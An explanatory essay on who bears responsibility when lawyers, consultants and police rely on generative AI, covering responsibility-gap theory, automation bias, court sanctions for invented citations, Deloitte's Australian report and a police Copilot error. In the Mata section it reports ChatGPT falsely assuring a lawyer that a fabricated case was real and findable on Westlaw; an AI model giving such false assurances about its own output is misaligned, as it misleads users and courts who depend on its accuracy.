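# Who is responsible when professionals rely on AI: liability, skill and overconfidence

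## What it means to keep a human responsible for AI output

Lawyers, doctors, programmers, consultants and public officials now do part of their work with generative AI, software that produces text, code or advice on request. Most of these tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write text or code. LLM output sometimes contains hallucinations, false content presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Employers, regulators and sellers usually respond by keeping a human in the loop, a person who must review the output, approve it or be able to override it before it takes effect, and who is then responsible for it.

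Suppose a building surveyor inspects a house for a buyer, an LLM turns her typed notes into a twelve-page report, and she reads it through and signs it. According to the report, a previous owner renewed the roof in 2016, but nothing in her notes supports this. The roof is sixty years old, and within a year the buyer has to pay for a new one. At least five parties could be held responsible for the error: the surveyor, the senior colleague who supervises her, the firm that employs them both and chose the software, the company that sells the report-writing tool, and the developer of the underlying model.

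### Blame, duty and liability

Calling one of the five "responsible" can mean different things. Moral responsibility means that someone can fairly be blamed or praised for an outcome. Professional duty is what someone must do because of her role. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a surgeon, who must guard against harm in the operation because she is the surgeon, whatever her contract says. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm or suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. In a negligence claim, it depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done.

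Duty, liability and blame can fall on different people. Suppose the supervisor had set the surveyor a quota of eight reports a day and assured her that the tool only copied facts from her notes. The surveyor still has a duty to check the report because she signed it as a surveyor, and her professional body may discipline her for failing to do so. The buyer will probably claim money from the firm, which took the fee and in many legal systems is liable for its employees' negligence. But much of the blame seems to belong to the supervisor. If it then emerges that the tool's seller knew it made up dates and kept quiet, much of the blame shifts to the seller, while the surveyor's duty and the firm's liability to the buyer may not change.

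Baum and colleagues also separate blame from answerability, the obligation to give one's reasons when someone entitled to them asks. An answerable person may justify what she did, denying any fault. The surveyor, for example, might say that she checked the date against a public record and the record was wrong. Or she may offer an excuse, conceding that the sentence should never have gone out but pointing to the assurance she had received. She is open to blame only if neither the justification nor the excuse succeeds.

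### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she knew the relevant facts (the epistemic condition) and had control, meaning that she could decide freely and had an alternative. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias used these conditions to explain how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do and, through the operating manual, transfers control of it to the operator. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects an explosion or can control one.

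Machines that learn disrupt this division. A programmer who writes software line by line can inspect every instruction, and any error is the programmer's own. A neural network, the kind of system LLMs are built on, stores information in numerical weights that nobody can read like a list, so its designer can only test it and watch what it does. If the system keeps learning in use, even the tests go out of date. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody else had control over the lift either. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where no person meets the conditions for blame.

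Matthias's argument mostly treats moral responsibility and liability as the same thing, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it needs to. A firm can owe the buyer money even if nobody deserves blame, and he notes that societies already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxation and insurance.

It also fits the surveyor only in part. No engineer could have told her beforehand what the model would write about that roof, but she had inspected it and had her notes in front of her. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias dismisses the idea that a human expert should verify every result and take responsibility for it. The program was meant for places without an expert, he argues, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. Professional use of LLMs relies on the arrangement he dismissed, with an expert present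 and a machine that is worth having because it writes faster than she does. But his objection still partly applies, because checking each sentence as thoroughly as if she had written it would use up much of the time she saved. Without that check, she puts her name to statements she does not know to be true.

A different reply to Matthias is that such cases have too many responsible people. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener argued that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they did everything right. His model is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck alone. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents an account. By the same test, the engineers, testers and users of an AI system may all owe an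 account. In the paper on oversight, Kiener, Baum and colleagues hold that a user and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so one's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive and that most philosophers do not accept answerability without fault. David Shoemaker, for example, ties answerability to a person's judgement, so a driver with nothing to reconsider has nothing to answer for. Even if Kiener is right, he closes the responsibility gap by asking for less, namely an explanation and perhaps an apology. There may still be no one to blame, and Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of the buyer's financial loss.

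### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about the risk of blaming the wrong person, whereas the responsibility gap is a worry that nobody will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

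One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Brazil to France that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without speed readings the autopilot could not work, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the pilots fly without the usual protections against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. A stall begins at an angle of about 10 degrees, but the angle then reached 41. The computer rejected such an extreme reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly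 lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the tubes froze.

The causes listed by the French investigators included the frozen tubes, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the crew's training and the crew's responses. Elish found that American news outlets led with the pilots. A typical story mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about icing in the tubes on this model and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

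Elish thinks the rules encourage this. United States regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have upheld that for decades, even as computers have taken over more of the flying. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the human the specified time to take over. They don't certify how the pilot and autopilot work together, so when the problem is in that interaction, only the pilot can officially have failed.

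The crash is an imperfect example, because recovering from a stall is basic airmanship and Elish grants that the pilots had enough information to react. She claims that the system left them badly placed to use it, which is a matter of degree. She also limits the idea to public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and does not offer it as a theory of legal liability. She accepts, too, that some automated systems don't produce a crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Months of inquiry had traced the fault before the public heard of the accidents.

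Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see the same shift of blame in current AI practice. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they draw on the study of industrial disasters to argue that accidents arise from whole systems of people, organisations and machines, and that many approaches to AI safety push responsibility down to front-line developers and end users. The surveyor with a quota and a false assurance looks like a candidate for the crumple zone, while one with a free afternoon and a warning on the screen is much less of a candidate, if at all. Whether it is fair to blame the user in the cases between them is disputed.

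### Relying too much, too little, or with too much confidence

A human check is only as good as the reviewer's judgment of when to trust the machine. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The surveyor made an error of commission by signing the sentence about the 2016 roof. If the draft had left out a cracked chimney and the surveyor had not noticed, that would have been an error of omission. It would probably have been harder to catch, because the draft would have contained no false sentence to spot.

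The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement. After what happened with the roof, the surveyor might start deleting the tool's warnings about damp, even if it is right about damp more often than she is. How often someone follows or overrules a machine therefore doesn't show whether they are biased or using good judgement, unless we also know how reliable the machine and the person are at the particular task.

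They also depend on whether the person knows how reliable she is. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. The surveyor is well calibrated if, out of a hundred statements she feels 90 per cent sure of, about ninety are true.

The best-known finding about poor calibration comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In four studies, they gave Cornell undergraduates a test and then asked them to estimate their ability as a percentile, where 50 is average. In three of the studies, the students also guessed how many questions they had answered correctly. The figures below are for the lowest-scoring quarter of students.

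| Test | Students in the study | Actual percentile (lowest quarter) | Percentile they gave their own ability | Correct answers, believed and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging jokes, against professional comedians' ratings | 65 | 12th | 58th | not asked |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12th | 68th | 14.2 and 9.6 of 20 |
| English grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th | 12.9 and 9.2 of 20 |
| Logic puzzles with cards | 140 | 13th | 55th | 5.5 and 0.3 of 10 |

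This is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the people who do worst at a task overestimate their performance most. Some of the effect may be a statistical artefact, and Scientific American reports that the percentile measure exaggerates it. The weakest students generally thought they were about average or somewhat above, not better than the strongest students. Students in the top quarter ranked themselves too low, apparently because they assumed that their classmates had found the test as easy as they had.

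Kruger and Dunning attribute the overestimation to the fact that the skill needed to do a task is often the same skill needed to judge whether someone has done it well. A person who does not know a grammar rule will break it and, for the same reason, will not notice the mistake. To test this, they had students who scored in the top and bottom quarters of the grammar test mark five classmates' papers some weeks later. The weak students marked less accurately, and seeing better answers than their own did not lower their opinion of themselves. In the card puzzle study, a random half of the students received a short training packet in logic. Before the training, the low scorers in that half thought they had solved 5.3 of the ten problems. Afterwards they lowered their estimate to 1.0, which was close to the truth. Low scorers who had spent the time on an unrelated task raised their estimate slightly,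 from 5.8 to 6.3.

### Skill in the profession and skill with the tool

If Kruger and Dunning are right, reviewing an AI draft takes much the same knowledge as writing the draft oneself. Skill with the tool is separate, and includes knowing how to instruct an LLM, that it can invent a plausible date, and which parts of a draft are most likely to be wrong. A surveyor with thirty years' experience may lack this skill and never think to check the date given for a roof. A trainee who has used the tool every day for a year may check all the dates and still pass a paragraph that describes rot as harmless staining.

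The junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots watch the systems more than they handle the controls, so they were used to the automation and had much less practice flying without it. Elish reports the view that deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a tool, was a main reason they did not carry out the stall recovery. In *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) warn more broadly about technology that outgrows its operators' ability to understand it.

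The two skills may also affect confidence differently. Someone who knows the profession well can judge a draft against that knowledge, but someone who is skilled only with the tool gets polished text every time and may come to feel competent without getting any better at telling a good report from a bad one. Kruger and Dunning noted that people overestimate themselves only when they have at least some sense that they could produce an answer, and few people think they can translate Slovenian proverbs. An LLM will supply the translation at once, which may make the person using it less aware of how little Slovenian they know.

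## Lawyers who filed invented court decisions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the case because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, sets a two-year limit for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. He had litigated for about thirty years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. So he tried the chatbot ChatGPT, which he had never used and took to be a "super search engine". When he asked it for cases that supported his argument, it made them up.

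Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. According to Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), six of the decisions did not exist. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find them. Castel could not either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca then filed excerpts that Schwartz had collected, but ChatGPT had written those too. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts with a claim over one man's death, changes to another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

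Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. But he gave two accounts of when he asked. His affidavit of May 2023 strongly suggested that he had asked before at least one of the filings and that the answer had misled him. In June he stated that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. If the second account is true, he was not trying to verify the case before filing. He also did not tell the court that he had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it.

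Schwartz testified that when he couldn't find the case, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent one. If that is true, he showed clear automation bias by trusting ChatGPT, which he was using for the first time, over his own failed search. But a lawyer facing sanctions has good reason to say he was fooled, and Judge Castel did not believe that Schwartz had stayed fooled for as long as he claimed. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client, Mata, and to the real judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the fake opinions.

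### What a signature certifies

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a paper in a federal civil case, or later argues for it, certifies that its legal claims have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who signs a paper is responsible for this certification even if someone else did the research. LoDuca had trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel held that this did not count as an inquiry, especially since LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law.

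In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association said that lawyers must understand what AI tools can and cannot do, and must independently verify the output before relying on it, as Rovini (2026) summarises it in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*. Asking a chatbot whether a case it cited is real is not independent verification. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that lawyers must at least read the decisions they rely on. The Sixth Circuit similarly held in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), which Calvert (2026) describes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, that lawyers must verify both the citations and the propositions they submit, whatever tools they use, and it listed six steps for doing so.

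Everyone who signs a court filing has a duty to check it, but the heavier penalties usually require something close to moral blame. In the Second Circuit, a judge acting without a request from the other side can impose Rule 11 sanctions only for bad faith. Bad faith includes conscious avoidance, where someone knows that a fact is highly probable and avoids confirming it. Judge Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would not have been enough. If the other side asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct can be enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

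### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In December 2024 the toy company Flycatcher sued several sellers, including Affable Avenue, for trademark infringement and related wrongs. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, worked alone. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the lawsuit, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed and gave him a day to withdraw it, then a second day. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft for him. MacMull refused and told the court.

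At a hearing that August, Feldman said he had given up his subscription to a research database because of the cost. He had no time to visit a bar association library that offered Westlaw and Lexis, so he found cases through Google. He then ran arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used a second program, Paxton AI, to check the brief's citations, and finally ran the brief through AI again. He never checked the citations himself. He suspected that the AI checks had introduced the errors.

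Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* of 5 February 2026 rejects most of Feldman's account as incoherent and accepts only that AI had hallucinated the cases. She added that Feldman would have broken Rule 11 even if his whole account were true, because he had cited cases in his filings without reading them. During three rounds of review, nobody compared the brief with the decisions it cited, so each program could pass on the previous one's errors or add to them.

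He also carried on after the court had warned him. When the court ordered him to explain the first brief, he filed a response that compared his duties to those of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. It also attributed a passage to the *Mata* ruling that actually came from an article about the case. Two weeks before the hearing, he submitted a draft reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. He had meant to cite a real decision, which he had cited correctly months earlier.

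Failla found bad faith and entered default judgment against Affable, so Affable lost without a ruling on whether it had done what Flycatcher alleged. She acknowledged that this was extreme and said she had considered lesser sanctions, but none of her warnings had stopped Feldman. In October 2026 she ordered him to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She had cut the fees by a tenth, largely because Feldman, as a lawyer working alone, had a limited ability to pay, the National Law Review (2026) reports.

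The client, Affable, bore the largest loss. It lost its whole defence, including any good arguments it may have had, though the amount was not yet known because Failla left the damages to be assessed later. Her opinion contains no finding that Affable knew about the citations. She relied on *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which a party is bound by what its lawyer does. One argument for that rule is that Affable hired Feldman and Flycatcher did not, so it would be odd for Flycatcher to suffer for his conduct. But a client usually hires a lawyer because it cannot do the legal work itself, so it is badly placed to notice a false citation. Affable's likely remedy is a malpractice claim against Feldman, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), but that may not recover much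 unless he is insured.

Sometimes the client shares the fault. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery, a federal court in Oregon permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims in December 2025 after their briefs cited 15 invented cases. It fined the lead lawyer $15,500. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* says the evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs had helped produce the citations. That gives the dismissal a justification missing in *Flycatcher*. A Texas bankruptcy judge ordered both a lawyer and his clients to pay nearly $30,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

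### Several lawyers and one brief

Feldman had no colleagues to catch his mistakes, but review by colleagues can also fail. In December 2025, in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois court sanctioned a firm of roughly 440 lawyers $50,000 and the partner who had drafted the text another $10,000. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that the partner, who had eleven years' experience, had used ChatGPT. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but had not understood that it could invent case law. She also knew that other partners would review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer, who signed the filing, did not think his final review included checking the cases.

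Each lawyer could assume that someone else had checked the cases. The firm had earlier required its leadership and IT department to approve any use of AI in briefs, but had replaced this rule with an instruction to review the output meticulously. Several of its lawyers, including the partner who drafted the filing, had published articles on the danger of using AI without verification. Another court had sanctioned her for a filing with at least 12 invalid citations. The split between the firm and the drafter seems reasonable to me as a matter of blame, since she created the error and the firm's review process made nobody clearly responsible for reading the cases.

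Some judges now expect opposing counsel to catch invented cases too. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in an appeal to the Seventh Circuit in Chicago. He had copied them from another brief that nobody could locate. The court admonished him but went no further, because the error was unintentional, he was contrite, and the cases supported an undisputed legal standard. The judges added that opposing counsel's failure to notice "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". That remark did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief, according to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

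Failing to notice an opponent's fake cases can still hurt a lawyer or client. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over visits to a pet dog, in which one side's lawyer cited two fake cases. The other side's lawyer didn't notice they were fake and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. On appeal, her client argued that the judge had relied on cases that did not exist. The appeal court agreed, but held that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had failed to check. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. His objection is reasonable when the sanction is a fine, but it is weaker in the dog case, because the lawyer had put the fake cases into her own draft order.

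Local counsel, who are admitted in a district and file papers there for lawyers from elsewhere, are in a more awkward position because they often haven't written what they file. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over authorities invented by AI, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, as Keckley (2026) reports. The judge spared the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Earlier that year, a federal judge in Mississippi was less forgiving and warned local counsel against acting as a "rubberstamp". A lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline somewhat resembles Elish's operator in the moral crumple zone, because his name is on work he barely controlled. But unlike a pilot in a stall, he can refuse to sign or ask for more time.

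### How many cases there are, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps the best-known count of such cases. By mid-2026 he had recorded 1,600 from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The latest figures that separate lawyers from laypeople are from the start of June, when the database held 1,058 American cases. About 60 per cent of those involved people representing themselves and 40 per cent involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

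Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. It also does not record how many filings people prepared with AI and got right, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it. The 60 per cent figure does not show that laypeople make this mistake more often than lawyers, because it also depends on how many filings each group writes with AI and on whether judges and opponents check laypeople's citations more suspiciously.

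### Lawyers and people without one

Rule 11 formally imposes the same duty on an "unrepresented party" as on a lawyer, but it requires an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, so a court may expect less of someone with no legal training. Two early cases in the database ended differently. In Western Australia in 2023, a man representing himself cited fictitious authorities in a criminal appeal. The court dismissed the appeal for lack of merit and imposed no penalty for the citations. In Maine a month later, a court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees and costs.

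Courts can impose more penalties on a lawyer than on a layperson. The Mississippi judge barred two lawyers from her court for two years, and the Oregon court sent its decision in the winery case to the state bar. Calvert recounts that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let Michael Morgan, a Florida lawyer, appear in a case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned him the year before over eight invented cases. A layperson has no licence or professional reputation to lose, but may lose the case and have to pay costs.

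Treating laypeople more gently makes sense if blame depends on knowledge. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance after so many news stories, training courses and judicial warnings. Someone fighting an eviction alone may have seen none of them. But checking whether a case exists takes little legal skill. Schwartz admitted he knew of free websites that show a decision when someone types in its citation, and laypeople can use them too. A fake case also wastes just as much of the opponent's time when a layperson cites it. Ordering a layperson to cover that cost can be fair even when a fine would not be, because compensation does not require blame.

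### When the case is real but the description is false

Holding the signer responsible for an invented case is easy to defend. The lawyer can check in minutes, often for free, whether the case exists, and has full control over what goes into the brief, so Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise. Feldman complained that not everyone can afford Westlaw, but the bar library had it, and the brief he was answering contained the correct version of one of his false citations.

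The argument is weaker when the case exists and the AI has misdescribed it. The Fifth Circuit observed in *Fletcher* that the problem now often takes this form, with false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases. In the Illinois case, the firm at first admitted to one false citation out of 58, and the opponents then found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the text. One reason for the shift may be that many legal research tools first retrieve real documents and then write an answer from them. This should reduce invented cases, but the answer can still link to a real case and misstate what it says. Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found in 2025 that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, though those rates may have changed since.

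Lawyers' duty to verify clearly covers these errors, since both *Park* and *Farris* require more than confirming that a case exists. But checking for them takes more work. A text search usually exposes a false quotation, but someone has to read and understand a ruling to catch a false account of it. For a brief with sixty citations, that could take days, and it requires the kind of legal knowledge that Schwartz lacked in federal law. Courts therefore can't defend the duty on the ground that checking is quick, but it is still fair, because lawyers had to read their cases long before AI existed and clients pay them to do it.

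Courts find it harder to punish lawyers for misreading a real decision than for citing an invented one. Lawyers often argue about what decisions mean, and Judge Castel noted that a merely incorrect statement of law does not justify sanctions under the part of Rule 11 he applied. A subtle misreading by an AI tool can look just like a weak argument by a human. The Illinois judge stressed that the fourteen errors included nonexistent quotations and fabricated holdings, and were not matters of nuance. Courts will probably keep punishing blatant errors like these, while many subtler ones pass as ordinary bad lawyering.

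### Whether the penalties deter anyone

The largest penalties have grown since *Mata*, though small ones remain common.

| Case | False material | Penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | 6 invented decisions | $5,000 | Castel |
| *Mid Central v. HoosierVac*, May 2025 | 6 invented cases | $6,000 | Rovini |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, September 2025 | 21 invented citations and quotations | $10,000 | Rovini |
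| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, December 2025 | 14 citations that did not support the text, by the opponents' count | $60,000 in total | Mondaq |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 | 15 invented cases, 8 invented quotations | $15,500, the opponents' fees, and dismissal of the claims | Washington State Bar Association |
| *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, 2026 | At least 23 invented cases | $7,500 for the lawyer and $2,500 for the client, partly for a frivolous appeal | Rovini |
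| Louisiana federal court, May 2026 | 7 false or misrepresented quotations | $1,000 and a three-hour course | The Straits Times |

The number of known cases rose over the same period, increasing eightfold in one year in Charlotin's data. More people were using AI, and more opponents and judges were looking for its mistakes, so the increase does not prove that sanctions fail, and it might have been larger without them.

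Individual cases are not much better as evidence, because judges write long opinions about lawyers who carry on after a warning. A lawyer who read about *Mata* and started checking every citation would not appear in any database. Feldman ignored repeated warnings, and in *LeTennier* more than half of the invented cases came after the other side had pointed out the problem. The Louisiana lawyer knew that his first draft contained fabricated quotations because a law clerk had found some, but he asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread.

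The penalties give lawyers a stronger reason to confess once someone catches them than to check their citations beforehand, particularly if they think that nobody will look. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca questioned the cases. The Illinois judge considered the most serious misconduct to be what the lawyers did once they had time to find and disclose their errors. In another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a firm that had cited two fake cases avoided sanctions after it promptly admitted the error and took steps to correct it.

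Paying opponents to look for false citations may therefore do more than raising the fines. When Feldman argued that MacMull's investigation had been unnecessary, Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report those their opponents file. In May 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals also awarded $8,044 in attorney fees to a party that had to answer a brief with six fake citations (Mealey's, *Oregon Panel Awards $8,044 In Attorney Fees For Responding To Fake Cites*, 2026).

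## Two institutions that relied on invented facts: Deloitte Australia and West Midlands Police

In 2025 Deloitte Australia and West Midlands Police each gave a public body a document containing facts that an AI tool had invented. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it personally, but consultancies and police forces issue documents in the organisation's name, often after several people have drafted, edited and approved them. This makes it harder to say who should have caught a false statement.

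### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte was to check whether the system's code matched the law and the department's policy, for a fee of about A$440,000. It delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

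Three days earlier, an official had emailed Deloitte a list of faults in the draft. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the email. Several footnote links were broken, some only because of a stray space in the address, and the official called them formatting issues.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, realised that some of the sources did not exist, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. In late August the Australian Financial Review put a list of errors to the department. Deloitte had cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, one of them on five pages. It had given a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular software design, although Carney was writing about the conditions attached to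 welfare. It had also attributed two quoted sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. The orders contain neither the sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers.

### What Deloitte disclosed, and to whom

In a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which was looking into the matter, Deloitte (2025) described two separate uses of AI. The first was an LLM for analysing the system's code, which the employment department had agreed to after Deloitte sent it a proposal that set out the risks. The second was just before publication, when the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format" the citations. Deloitte called these publishing tasks, but an LLM asked to complete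 a half-finished citation may fill the gap with a plausible title, so the team needed to check each result against the source. According to Deloitte, every member of the team had taken training that stressed such checks, and the team's review corrected some errors but missed others.

Deloitte also told Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, denied this in a letter that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI. Deloitte later conceded this, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Rishniw also wrote that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she demanded that it repay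 the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte repaid the instalment of A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the total fee.

The department published a corrected report on 3 October. Its methodology section now disclosed that an LLM had analysed the code, the use the department had approved. When Deloitte listed its changes for the department, it did not mention disclosing the tools used for the citations and the case summary. Readers of the new version could easily conclude that the approved tool had caused the errors.

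Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings. That may well be true, since much of the work was comparing code with legislation. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also noted in a briefing that a separate report on the same system shared themes with Deloitte's recommendations, including the system's poor fit with the law. But if Deloitte could replace so many sources without changing its recommendations, it had probably not relied on them much, and they had made the report look better researched than it was.

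Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed the review behind the corrected version, but that review seems to have missed errors too. The department says on its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) that it replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

The consequences for Deloitte went beyond the refund. Finance wrote to every Commonwealth agency that had hired the firm in the past year, asking about the standard of its work. By December 2025 it was also reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Employment officials said they might seek more money if Finance found a breach of the supplier code. The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm, and Employment's secretary, Natalie James, believed that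 Deloitte had disciplined staff. A similar allegation had by then surfaced in Canada over a report Deloitte wrote for a provincial government, according to Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025).

### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

The Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council convened a safety advisory group, a panel of police, council and other representatives that advises on the conditions for an event. West Midlands Police at first planned for away supporters to attend, but changed their minds after speaking to Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October the group advised Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The prime minister and others criticised the ban, and the group arranged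 to reconsider it on 24 October. Its chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing.

The police stated in their report that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a member of the force told inspectors the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination. Sir Andy Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who assesses how well police forces work.

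The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the police first mentioned it to the group eight days later. Copilot may still have contributed to the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that confidential evidence traced some of the police's key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query. A letter that the operation's senior commander sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision, already contained some AI-derived material. The police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies aloud on 16 October, but Cooke pointed out that the commanders would have had them in mind. Nobody has published which claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, so its influence on the ban remains unclear.

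### What the chief constable told MPs

The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee on 1 December 2025 that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee to admit that the source was Copilot. He apologised and said he had honestly believed what he told them, based on advice he had received.

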